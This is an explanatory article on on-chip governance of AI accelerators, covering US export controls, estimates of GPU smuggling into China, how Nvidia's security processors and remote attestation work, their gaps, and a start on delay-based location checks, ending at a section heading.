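# On-chip governance: security coprocessors that report the location, state and use of AI chips

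## AI chips, export controls and the idea of on-chip governance

On-chip governance is the use of hardware and firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a chip) in or beside an AI chip to verify facts about the chip or enforce conditions on its use. The facts might include which country the chip is in, whether its firmware is genuine and how much computing it has done. A condition might be that the chip slows down or stops when its licence expires. Many designs assign these tasks to a security coprocessor, a small processor separate from the chip's main computing cores that holds keys, checks firmware and signs reports. Much of the interest in on-chip governance arises because the United States restricts where advanced AI chips may go but has no dependable way to find out where they went.

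### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. Analysts often use one of these, the H100, as a unit of comparison, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" according to how many operations they perform per second.

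Training the largest AI models takes many chips working together. An H100 performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. One H100 running constantly at its peak would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. A hundred thousand would take twelve days at peak, and longer in practice because chips spend part of a real run waiting for data. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results over very fast links, so developers usually put them in one data centre or on one campus. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for training a frontier system, meaning one at or near the limit of current capabilities. It also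 reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade.

Very few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia dominates the design and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the fabrication. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet type that prints the finest circuits. A new manufacturer would need tens of billions of dollars for a plant and years of experience to run it. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end data-centre AI chips.

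Governments that want to control AI turn to hardware because chips have to be manufactured, shipped and plugged in, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. He warns that this means of control is temporary, since it depends on chip manufacturing staying as concentrated as it is now. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started designing their own chips, and Huawei sells accelerators in China that were developed independently of Nvidia.

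### Export controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced computing chips to China. The rules define the restricted chips by performance and also cover chipmaking equipment. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), exporters now needed permission to sell some consumer graphics cards, and for sales to dozens more countries that officials suspected of passing chips on to China.

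The controls have been tightened and loosened several times since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended licensing worldwide, but the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it relented. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to selected Chinese customers. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Its conditions include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United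 States.

The latest change, and the most relevant here, is a rule on remote access (renting computing power over a network) that BIS released on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must now obtain a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also covers chips already installed, so a foreign data centre that later takes on such a customer needs an authorisation it did not need before. Whether a chip is lawfully used can therefore depend on who is currently renting it, which shipping documents do not show. The same rule formally rescinds the worldwide framework of 2025 and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

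Enforcers have never had much information even on the simpler question of where a chip is. According to CNAS, neither exporters nor Commerce officials can reliably tell who holds an AI chip once it has left the country. Exporters check the buyer's name against the Entity List, a government roster of blacklisted organisations, but a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. Ansari argues more generally that the controls depend on verifying end use after sale and detecting diversion (the movement of an exported chip to a place or user its export terms do not allow), but provide no way to do either.

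Physical inspection is of limited help. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre until inspectors had visited, and then shipped them to China. In a larger, unresolved case, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the difference of about 50,000, and an inventory shows at best what was on site when it was taken. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to an Associated Press report published by ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

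### How many chips have been smuggled

The most careful public estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with 90% confidence that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

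Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways, from chips diverted and from chips resold. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then be sold in China.

To estimate diversion, the analysts built a database of allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated claims, assuming reports were about 80% accurate, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their median guess is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A simulation that drew values for each uncertain quantity thousands of times produced a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000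 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of vendors in the Chinese grey market by the volume each one handles. Reporters had counted dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. The volume per vendor is far less certain. The model uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and a higher range for the months in 2025 when the H20 ban pushed up demand. After an upward correction for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, the resale estimate had a median of about 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published figure combines the resale and diversion estimates, with more weight on diversion.

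The estimate should be treated with caution for several reasons, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges. Two cases, the prosecution of several employees of the server maker Supermicro and the press reports about Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on most of the allegations. The detection rate is close to a guess. Its range is 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note, and a rate near the bottom implies several times as much smuggling as a rate near the top. The blended interval is narrower than either of its parts because it comes from averaging two sets of draws. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, and the methods share some of their sources.

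Still, other estimates are similar. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. But he built on an earlier CNAS model that Epoch AI also borrowed from, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. The diversion found in documents is far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement notices and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments in Asian trade data, worth about $13.4 million in total. These findings are sound evidence that diversion continues, but they reveal almost nothing about its size.

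The problem is serious even at the low end of the estimate. The smuggled stock would then be 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill nearly three clusters of the size that O'Gara and colleagues describe, if anyone could gather it in one place. The range does not show whether investigators are catching most smuggling or very little of it.

It also leaves out remote access to rented chips, which requires no smuggling. Chinese firms have rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres since the first controls, and for most of that time the practice was generally lawful. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that such access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. A tracking device would not help here, because the rented chips are at their declared locations.

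### Verification and operating licences

The phrase "on-chip governance" entered the debate in January 2024 with CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They defined on-chip governance mechanisms as "secure physical mechanisms built directly into chips or associated hardware" that could serve as a platform for rules able to change over time. Later writers often prefer the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which means much the same thing. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed adapting the kinds of security features already in use. iPhones use security hardware to block unauthorised applications, and Google remotely checks that chips in its data centres are running uncorrupted software. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden such features sufficiently for the new purpose.

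The report separates two possible uses of such hardware, verification and operating licences. In verification, the user of a chip makes a claim about it, and the hardware lets another party, the verifier, check the claim without seeing the user's code or data. A developer might use this to show that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. The verifier may be the chip's owner, its maker, a regulator or another state. With an operating licence, the chip runs only while it has a current licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time.

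Verification and licensing differ in what happens when a user refuses to cooperate. Verification can reveal the refusal, because a chip that stops reporting is noticeable, but the chip keeps computing. A licence can stop the chip, and CNAS recommends licensing for owners who obtained chips in breach of an export agreement or who refuse a legally required check. Because it gives someone else control over the owner's hardware, licensing meets much stronger political resistance than verification does.

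A verifier would want to know a chip's location, security state and use. Location is the most obvious, given the smuggling figures. The security state covers whether the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date and whether anyone has tampered with the chip. Use covers how much computing the chip has done and, in more ambitious schemes, what kind. Use matters to export law because chips can be rented remotely, and it already mattered to domestic regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, yet Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves. Reports of location and use depend on the security state, since a chip running doctored firmware can report any location and any workload its owner likes.

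CNAS argued that good mechanisms would let Washington loosen its export controls. If officials could see how exported chips were being used, they could target controls at particular users and uses, and American firms would lose fewer sales. O'Gara and colleagues share this hope but doubt that controls on China would be loosened much, because the confidence needed to roll them back might have to be extremely high and governments would probably want to keep other layers of defence anyway. They think reliable reporting is more likely to spare third countries from new restrictions, such as the licence requirements that BIS placed on Southeast Asia in November 2026.

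### Keys, signatures and certificates

On-chip governance depends on a verifier being able to trust messages from a machine it cannot see, in a building owned by someone with a motive to lie. Digital signatures serve this purpose.

A device generates a pair of large numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. To sign a message, the device feeds the message and the private key into a fixed mathematical procedure, which produces a short string of digits called the signature. Anyone can check the signature by running a second procedure on the message, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds if the matching private key produced that signature for that exact message, and fails if even one character has changed since. Working out the private key from the public key is possible in principle, but would take impractically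 long with present computers and keys of a proper length.

This leaves the verifier with a public key but no way to tell which chip it belongs to. A smuggler could generate a new key pair on a laptop and claim that it belonged to an H100 in Kuala Lumpur. To prevent this, the manufacturer records each chip's public key in the factory and signs a certificate linking that key to the chip's identification number. Once the verifier has obtained the manufacturer's own public key through a trustworthy channel, it can use that one key to check the certificates of a million chips.

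Remote attestation lets a regulator check what firmware a particular chip is running. The regulator sends the chip a new random number. The chip's security hardware measures the firmware, signs a message containing the measurement and the random number, and returns it with the certificate. The regulator checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key, then the message with the chip's public key. Finally, it confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so that the owner cannot have replayed an old answer from when the chip was running acceptable firmware. A licence uses the same mathematics with the roles reversed, so the issuer signs the licence and the chip checks the signature before it will operate.

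A valid signature shows that the message was signed with the private key, but not that the message is true. If the meter that counts operations is wrong, the chip will still produce a valid signature for the wrong number. And if the owner extracts the private key and copies it to another device, that device can answer in the chip's place from another country, an attack that O'Gara and colleagues single out against location checks. The mathematics of signatures is rarely the weak point. Keeping the key secret is harder, because the attacker may have physical possession of the chip that stores it.

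### Three classes of adversary

The protection that number needs depends on who is after it. CNAS uses "adversary" in the computer-security sense, to mean anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, whether a hostile state or a company dodging a regulation. It distinguishes three settings by how much the attackers are willing to spend and how much they mind being caught.

In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid being caught. For example, an established cloud company might want to understate the size of a customer's training run to avoid a reporting duty. It might alter a figure in a spreadsheet, but it would be very unlikely to hire a laboratory to open its own chips, because being caught would hurt it far more than filing the report.

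Attackers in a covertly adversarial setting will commit substantial resources if they can stay hidden. The Malaysian shell company, for example, rented data-centre space and staged a whole installation to satisfy inspectors. A mechanism can deter such attackers without being unbreakable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on the work of the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell to argue that cheating is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If each smuggler faced a 25% chance of detection, Epoch AI's median estimate, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain. At 80%, it would have to be more than 1.25 times the gain. Reports from the chips themselves are one way to raise the probability of detection.

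In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very heavily and do not care whether they are detected. The clearest case would be a state laboratory trying to extract the keys from smuggled chips held on its own territory. The only obstacle would be how well the chips' hardware resists the attack.

The class does not depend on wealth or nationality. A great power that has signed an AI treaty and wants to keep the benefits of membership will cheat covertly if it cheats at all. A chip can also move from one setting to another. The middleman who takes it out of Malaysia has strong reason to hide, but the dealer who resells it in Shenzhen has much less, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI notes. A location check is therefore most useful before the chip crosses the border, while someone still has something to lose by being caught. A licence meant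 to disable the chip afterwards has to withstand an owner who has plenty of time to take the chip apart.

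## How a security coprocessor proves a chip's identity and state

A signature proves little if the wrong party can read the private key. An AI chip's main cores run whatever program a customer loads, and an administrator controls the server around them, so if the key were in ordinary memory, the customer or the administrator could read it and sign any message. Chip designers therefore add a small processor with its own memory and firmware, and wire the chip so that only this processor can read the key.

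### The security processors in an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia publishes few details of this hardware. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, the program through which a server's operating system controls the GPU. They also recorded the messages between driver and chip, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

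The H100 has several small processors that share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware that will run the rest of the chip. The GPU System Processor handles initialisation, allocates resources and exchanges commands with the driver. A third processor, SEC2, has sole access to the chip's permanent key and appears to produce the attestation report. Some server boards add a Microchip controller outside the GPU that also checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware.

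Even this division of labour is partly a reconstruction. Nvidia engineers said in a conference talk that the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, but in the company's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues reply that the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is a fair answer for a cloud customer who already trusts Nvidia, but a foreign government that had to rely on the reports would have more reason to ask which firmware handles the key.

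These processors can observe much about how the chip starts but little about what it does afterwards. They can read the firmware they load, the permanent hardware settings and whether debugging access is open. They also handle the driver's requests for memory and other resources. The arithmetic runs on the main cores, and the attestation report doesn't describe it. Performance counters record activity on those cores, but Nvidia disables them in its full confidential-computing mode, according to its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). An observer could use the counters to infer what a customer was running, which the mode is meant to prevent.

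### The permanent key and the certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret number, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the chip. Each fuse is a microscopic link that can't be restored once blown, so the pattern of blown and intact fuses stores the number permanently.

The chip signs attestation reports with the private key of a second key pair, the Attestation Key, rather than the Device Identity Key. It computes this pair each time it starts, from the fused secret and measurements of its early firmware. The Device Identity Key then signs a certificate for the new public key. If someone altered the early firmware, the chip would compute a different Attestation Key, so the signature on a report is tied to the firmware as well as to the chip.

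The verifier then needs five certificates to connect the Attestation Key to Nvidia. The first covers the Attestation Key, the second covers the individual chip, and the other three belong to the factory provisioning authority, the chip model and Nvidia's root authority. The verifier can check each certificate's signature with the public key in the next, except for the root certificate, which is signed with its own key. Gu and colleagues found that only the first two certificates come from the GPU. The driver supplies the others, and a dishonest owner could tamper with it, so the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy.

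Nvidia can also revoke a certificate. The verifier checks each certificate's current status with an Nvidia server, using a protocol called OCSP, and includes a fresh random number in each request. If Nvidia knows that smugglers have taken a chip, it can revoke the chip's certificate, and any verifier that checks the status will then reject the chip's reports. The chip will still compute, though, for an owner who doesn't need to pass the check.

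### Secure boot and the problem of old firmware

Secure boot prevents the chip from running firmware that Nvidia did not sign. It starts with a small piece of code that nobody can change, and each stage checks the next before handing over control.

In the H100, the Foundation Security Processor starts by running code in read-only memory. That code checks Nvidia's signature on the processor's own firmware. The driver then sends the GPU System Processor's firmware in two parts, with the hashes, public keys and signatures needed to check it. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first part into the chip and verifies its signature. Once the first part is running, it loads and verifies the second. The firmware comes with ordinary driver updates, so the server's owner can deliver or withhold it but cannot change it without causing the check to fail. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver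 code that, from the Blackwell generation onward, SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor instead.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware then blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset, and that the GPU will therefore always run authenticated, uncorrupted firmware. Their conclusion holds only if the checking code has no exploitable flaw and the owner cannot defeat the hardware by physical means.

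Secure boot is also vulnerable to rollback attacks, in which someone reinstalls an older, flawed version of the firmware. Suppose Nvidia finds a flaw in its firmware and releases a corrected version. The flawed version still has a genuine signature, so if the chip checked only the signature, its owner could reinstall that version and exploit the flaw. The usual defence is to store a minimum version number in one-way fuses. Each important fix blows another fuse, which raises the minimum, and the boot code then rejects anything older. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that Nvidia's design covers, without describing the mechanism. CNAS proposed a stricter rule for on-chip governance, under which a hardened security module would block the chip from operating until its owner had installed the current version.

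### Measurement and reference values

Secure boot takes place inside the chip, where a remote verifier cannot observe it. The chip therefore measures its firmware and settings to give the verifier evidence of the outcome.

Measuring a piece of firmware means computing its hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A verifier that has the hash of the genuine firmware can therefore identify that firmware without receiving a copy.

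An H100 report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash and a description of its format and size. Nvidia's documentation for its reference service groups the components that it measures into six kinds:

- fixed hardware configuration
- the start-up firmware stored on the card, which Nvidia calls the VBIOS
- the state of the hardware after initialisation
- settings that can change while the chip runs
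- the low-level code that the driver loads onto the GPU
- blocks of signed proprietary data

The verifier needs an expected value to compare each hash with. Nvidia publishes these values in files called reference integrity manifests, which it generates whenever it builds a new driver or VBIOS. The idea is an industry standard. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* calls the expected values "assertions" and the values from the device "evidence", and the verifier checks that they match.

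Anyone can download these manifests. A walk-through on the wiki of the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, shows a query to Nvidia's server in April 2025 and the decoded manifest for one version of the ConnectX-7, a network adapter used in AI clusters. The manifest held five reference values: a short configuration code and four 512-bit hashes. The certificate used to verify its signature is valid until the end of 2039.

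The server's list also still included a driver for Hopper chips from the old 535 series. A match with a manifest shows that Nvidia published that version of the firmware at some point. Unless Nvidia has revoked the manifest's certificate, old versions can match as well as new ones, so a match does not rule out a rollback. To exclude flawed versions, a verifier also has to check the version number against its own minimum.

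### One report through Nvidia's attestation service

Nvidia's cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), performs these checks for customers. In a 2026 post, Nvidia described how Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre operators, uses NRAS. A check on a Blackwell GPU in Kuala Lumpur goes roughly as follows.

1. A small program that the operator has installed on the server asks the GPU for a report and supplies a random number.
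2. The GPU gathers its measurements, adds the random number, signs the result with its Attestation Key and returns it. The program collects the certificates and sends everything to NRAS over an encrypted connection.
3. NRAS checks the certificates up to Nvidia's root and asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then checks the report's signature and random number.
4. NRAS reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, fetches the two matching manifests, verifies their signatures and compares each measurement with the permitted values.
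5. NRAS issues a signed token with the results, and the operator sees a pass or a fail on a dashboard.

Fleet Intelligence repeats the check daily, or whenever the operator asks. For governance, a regulator would need to generate the random number itself, because an owner who picks the number can request a report today and present it as new next month. The regulator would also need to choose when each check happens, since an owner who knows when the next one is due can prepare for it.

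A failed check does not always indicate tampering. Some Hopper GPUs have faulty memory channels, which Nvidia can permanently disable by blowing fuses so that the customer need not return the chip. This repair changes the hardware configuration and therefore the measurements. Nvidia warned in an advisory that several drivers in its 550 series did not recognise repaired chips as legitimate and reported a mismatch. A newer driver fixed the problem. The error was an inconvenience for cloud operators, but if a regulator had tied an operating licence to the same check, honest owners would have lost the use of working chips. Any such scheme therefore needs a way to investigate a failure before acting on it.

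### Trusted execution environments

Nvidia built attestation as a commercial privacy feature. A hospital renting GPUs from a cloud company may not want the company's staff to see its patient records, and attestation lets the hospital check the machine before sending the records.

The hospital's data then go into a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Central processors (CPUs) had this feature first. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that one customer rents on a shared server) so that the operator's software cannot read it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's confidential mode extends this environment to the GPU by encrypting its link to the CPU. The hospital checks an attestation from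 the CPU, which covers the virtual machine, and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted link only after the chain of attestation passes.

A verifier needs the CPU's attestation report to detect an altered GPU driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that GPU attestation still passed after he had altered the driver. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. According to Intel's documentation, trust in the GPU rests on the CPU's trusted environment.

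The hospital is an honest customer that runs the check to protect itself from a suspect operator. When on-chip governance is used to enforce export controls, the customer may be the suspect, or may be working with the operator. The hardware that produces the evidence already exists, but its present design doesn't force an unwilling owner to provide any. Gu and colleagues describe how the user decides whether to switch the GPU into its ready state after a successful check. An owner can also leave confidential mode off and use the chip normally.

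Nvidia's confidential mode now supports workloads on more than one GPU. Nvidia's white paper of August 2025 describes this support, although Ansari, writing in April 2026, still gives its absence as the mode's central weakness. On Hopper, a single virtual machine can use eight GPUs, but data travel between them unencrypted. Blackwell also encrypts the links between up to eight GPUs. This removes the objection for a single server, but a training run on 100,000 chips would still involve more than 12,000 groups of eight, and a verifier would have to combine their reports and establish that they all belonged to the same job.

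The network between the servers could supply part of that evidence. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the company's recent network adapters and for the switch chips that connect its GPUs. Both use the same message protocol as the GPUs, SPDM. These reports, too, cover each device's identity and firmware but not the traffic that passes through it.

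### Which chips can attest, and who checks them

Nvidia added these features over several generations. According to Nvidia, its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta V100 of 2017. The company introduced confidential computing, and with it the full attestation report, in Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and continued both in Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Gu and colleagues extracted reports and certificates from an H100, showing that Hopper chips can attest in confidential mode, so the restriction comes from the fleet service rather than the chips. Nvidia's documentation is confusing on this point because its list of result fields still gives only Ampere (the generation before Hopper) and Hopper as valid architectures.

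This distinction matters for export controls. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, and the H200, which the US government now considers for sale there case by case, are both Hopper chips. So is the H100, on which Epoch AI based its unit of smuggled computing power. If H200 buyers had to submit regular attestations as a condition of sale, they could use hardware already on the chip, but Nvidia would have to extend its fleet service or someone else would have to build an equivalent.

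Nvidia is the default verifier, through its Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Nvidia says that NRAS runs in a cloud environment that is itself attested, which gives customers some assurance about the checking software. NRAS also records the unique identity of each GPU it checks and the IP address the request came from. An IP address is weak evidence of location, because an owner can route traffic through another country, but these records could still alert Nvidia when someone diverts chips without disguising their traffic.

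Other parties can run the check. Intel sells a competing service, Intel Trust Authority. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who are engineers at Intel and Nvidia, it lets customers set their own detailed acceptance rules for CPUs and GPUs. The service can pass the GPU's evidence to NRAS or use a local verifier. A regulator could run a local verifier itself and keep the results private. It would then no longer need Nvidia to judge each report, but it would still need Nvidia to define what counts as genuine, because the local verifier relies on Nvidia for the manifests and the certificate status. This may be acceptable to the US government, which can put questions to Nvidia under American law, but China would find it much harder to accept in a treaty.

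### What a valid report establishes

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the service's result. The important ones are below, sorted by what a regulator might want to know.

| What the verifier wants to know | Field in Nvidia's result |
|---|---|
| Whether Nvidia certified the key and still stands by it | Status and expiry date of each certificate |
| Which chip answered | Hardware model and unique identifier |
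| Whether the answer is new | Match between the random number sent and the one returned |
| Whether Nvidia published the firmware | Match with the manifests, and the version numbers |
| Whether the chip started properly | Secure-boot status and debugging status |
| Where the chip is | None |
| Who is using it, and for what | None |

A pass is strong evidence on the first five points. It shows that a key certified by Nvidia signed the report after the verifier chose its random number, and that the firmware and settings matched published values at that moment. The evidence becomes weaker over time. If Nvidia's protections hold, the owner cannot change the loaded firmware without resetting the chip, but they can reset it at any time. With daily checks, a chip could run a different signed firmware version for most of a day without any check recording it.

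The missing fields make attestation less useful for chip governance. Suppose a regulator sends a challenge to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, but the operator has already shipped the GPU to Shenzhen. The operator can forward the challenge over the internet, have the GPU sign it, and return the answer. Every field will pass, because the genuine chip with the right firmware has produced a fresh signature. The operator can do this without breaking any cryptography or opening the chip. The forwarded answer differs from a local one only in the extra time it takes.

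Attestation also doesn't show who is using a chip or what they are using it for. A genuine H200 with unchanged firmware would produce reports that look the same whether it was training a language model for a company on the Entity List or simulating the weather.

No field would reveal a copied key either, since anyone who extracted the secret from the fuses could compute an Attestation Key for approved firmware and sign a certificate for it. The verifier might notice if two machines claimed the same identity at once, but a careful thief would stop using the original chip first. The difficulty of extracting the secret depends on the hardware's physical defences. According to Nvidia's white paper, the company's confidential mode does not address sophisticated physical attacks.

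### Caliptra and open designs

Trusting this system largely means trusting Nvidia. The manifests contain hashes of firmware whose source code Nvidia mostly keeps private, so a match shows that the chip is running the code Nvidia intended, but not what that code does. The forum user who had altered his driver also asked whether he could reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU, and the reply did not offer a way to do so.

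Gu and colleagues had the same problem when they tested the firewall that confidential mode places around the GPU's control registers, which store its settings and status. They read all 4.2 million addresses in the relevant region of an H100. Nearly all returned zero, as they should if the firewall was hiding them, but 1,042 returned other values. These may well be harmless, since Nvidia says that a few registers stay open for routine management. The researchers could not tell, because there is no public description of what each register does, and they called on Nvidia to explain.

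AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the Caliptra project in 2022 to produce a shared root of trust that is open to inspection. A root of trust is the hardware and fixed code that must be correct for all later checks to be reliable. Caliptra is a design for a block that manufacturers can build into a CPU, GPU or other large chip. Much like Nvidia's own security processors, it derives keys from a secret in fuses combined with firmware measurements, checks signatures at start-up, refuses firmware below a minimum version and signs attestation reports. Unlike with Nvidia's processors, outside engineers can read how Caliptra does this, because the project publishes both the hardware description and the firmware.

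Caliptra appeals to people who design chips for use between rivals because the public can audit its logic. Ansari reports that the group behind the guarantee processor recommends building it on Caliptra or a similar project, OpenTitan, for this reason. The guarantee processor is a proposed auxiliary processor that would monitor an AI chip's instructions and data.

An open design removes only one reason for distrust. Inspectors can read the published hardware description, but they cannot easily confirm that the finished chip matches it, because checking a modern chip would mean examining billions of transistors and destroying the sample. The manufacturer still places the secret in the fuses and signs the certificates, so it could keep a copy of the secret or certify a key that belongs to no chip. Caliptra also covers only the root of trust, so the rest of a GPU's firmware could stay as closed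 as it is now. Openness is most useful when the verifier and the chip's maker do not trust each other, so a Chinese agency checking American chips would gain more from it than a US agency would.

### Cost and lead time

The cheapest option is to use hardware Nvidia already ships. Hopper and later chips have the fused keys, secure boot and signed reports, and Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence at no charge to data-centre GPU owners and operators. A government that wanted regular proof of identity and firmware would mainly have to pay for a verifier, a register of chips and staff to follow up on failures. It would also need a law or a condition of sale requiring owners to attest, because attestation is now voluntary.

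A firmware update could add functions to chips already in the field. According to Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, the H100 reached the market in late 2022, but Nvidia's software did not support confidential computing until July 2023, so early buyers gained the feature on hardware they already owned. CNAS suggested adding an early form of operating licence to exported chips in the same way. However, updates cannot change the read-only boot code or strengthen the physical protection around the key. Owners who dislike a new function can also decline to install it, unless the existing firmware will not run without it.

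Stronger protection requires a new chip design. Ansari reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers expected that, after 18 months to four years of development, it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. On these estimates, a programme that began in January 2027 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Both estimates are expert judgements, and the deployment time depends heavily on how quickly data centres replace old chips. Chips already sold would remain outside the scheme for as long as people kept using them.

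The factory process can cost more than the circuitry. In 2020, Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon studied embedding location tracking by doing the final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor's plant. He estimated that this would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The subcontractor charged much more for the room and its machines, and Infineon would have had to commit to minimum quantities and guarantee that the capacity was fully used. Infineon decided against it and now inserts a cryptographic key at its own factory, so that a customer can later confirm where the chip came from and that nobody has compromised it on the way.

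That estimate does not transfer directly to AI chips. On an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, an extra $3 would be negligible but an extra 150% would be prohibitive, and the true figure depends on how much longer each large chip would occupy the secure room. The minimum quantities would be less of a problem for Nvidia than for a company making microcontrollers in small batches. Infineon's experience still suggests that the expense lies less in the coprocessor, which takes up little of a large chip, than in the rooms, staff and records needed to give each chip its key, and the coprocessor's reports are only as trustworthy as those are.

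## How a chip's location can be checked by signal delay

In delay-based location verification, a landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends a chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. From this round-trip time, the verifier calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be. If an operator in Kuala Lumpur forwards the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, the signed reply is valid but arrives late, which is evidence that the chip may be elsewhere. The result is coarse, usually tens or hundreds of kilometres, but an export-control officer often needs to know only that the chip cannot be in China.

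### Why GPS and IP addresses are not enough

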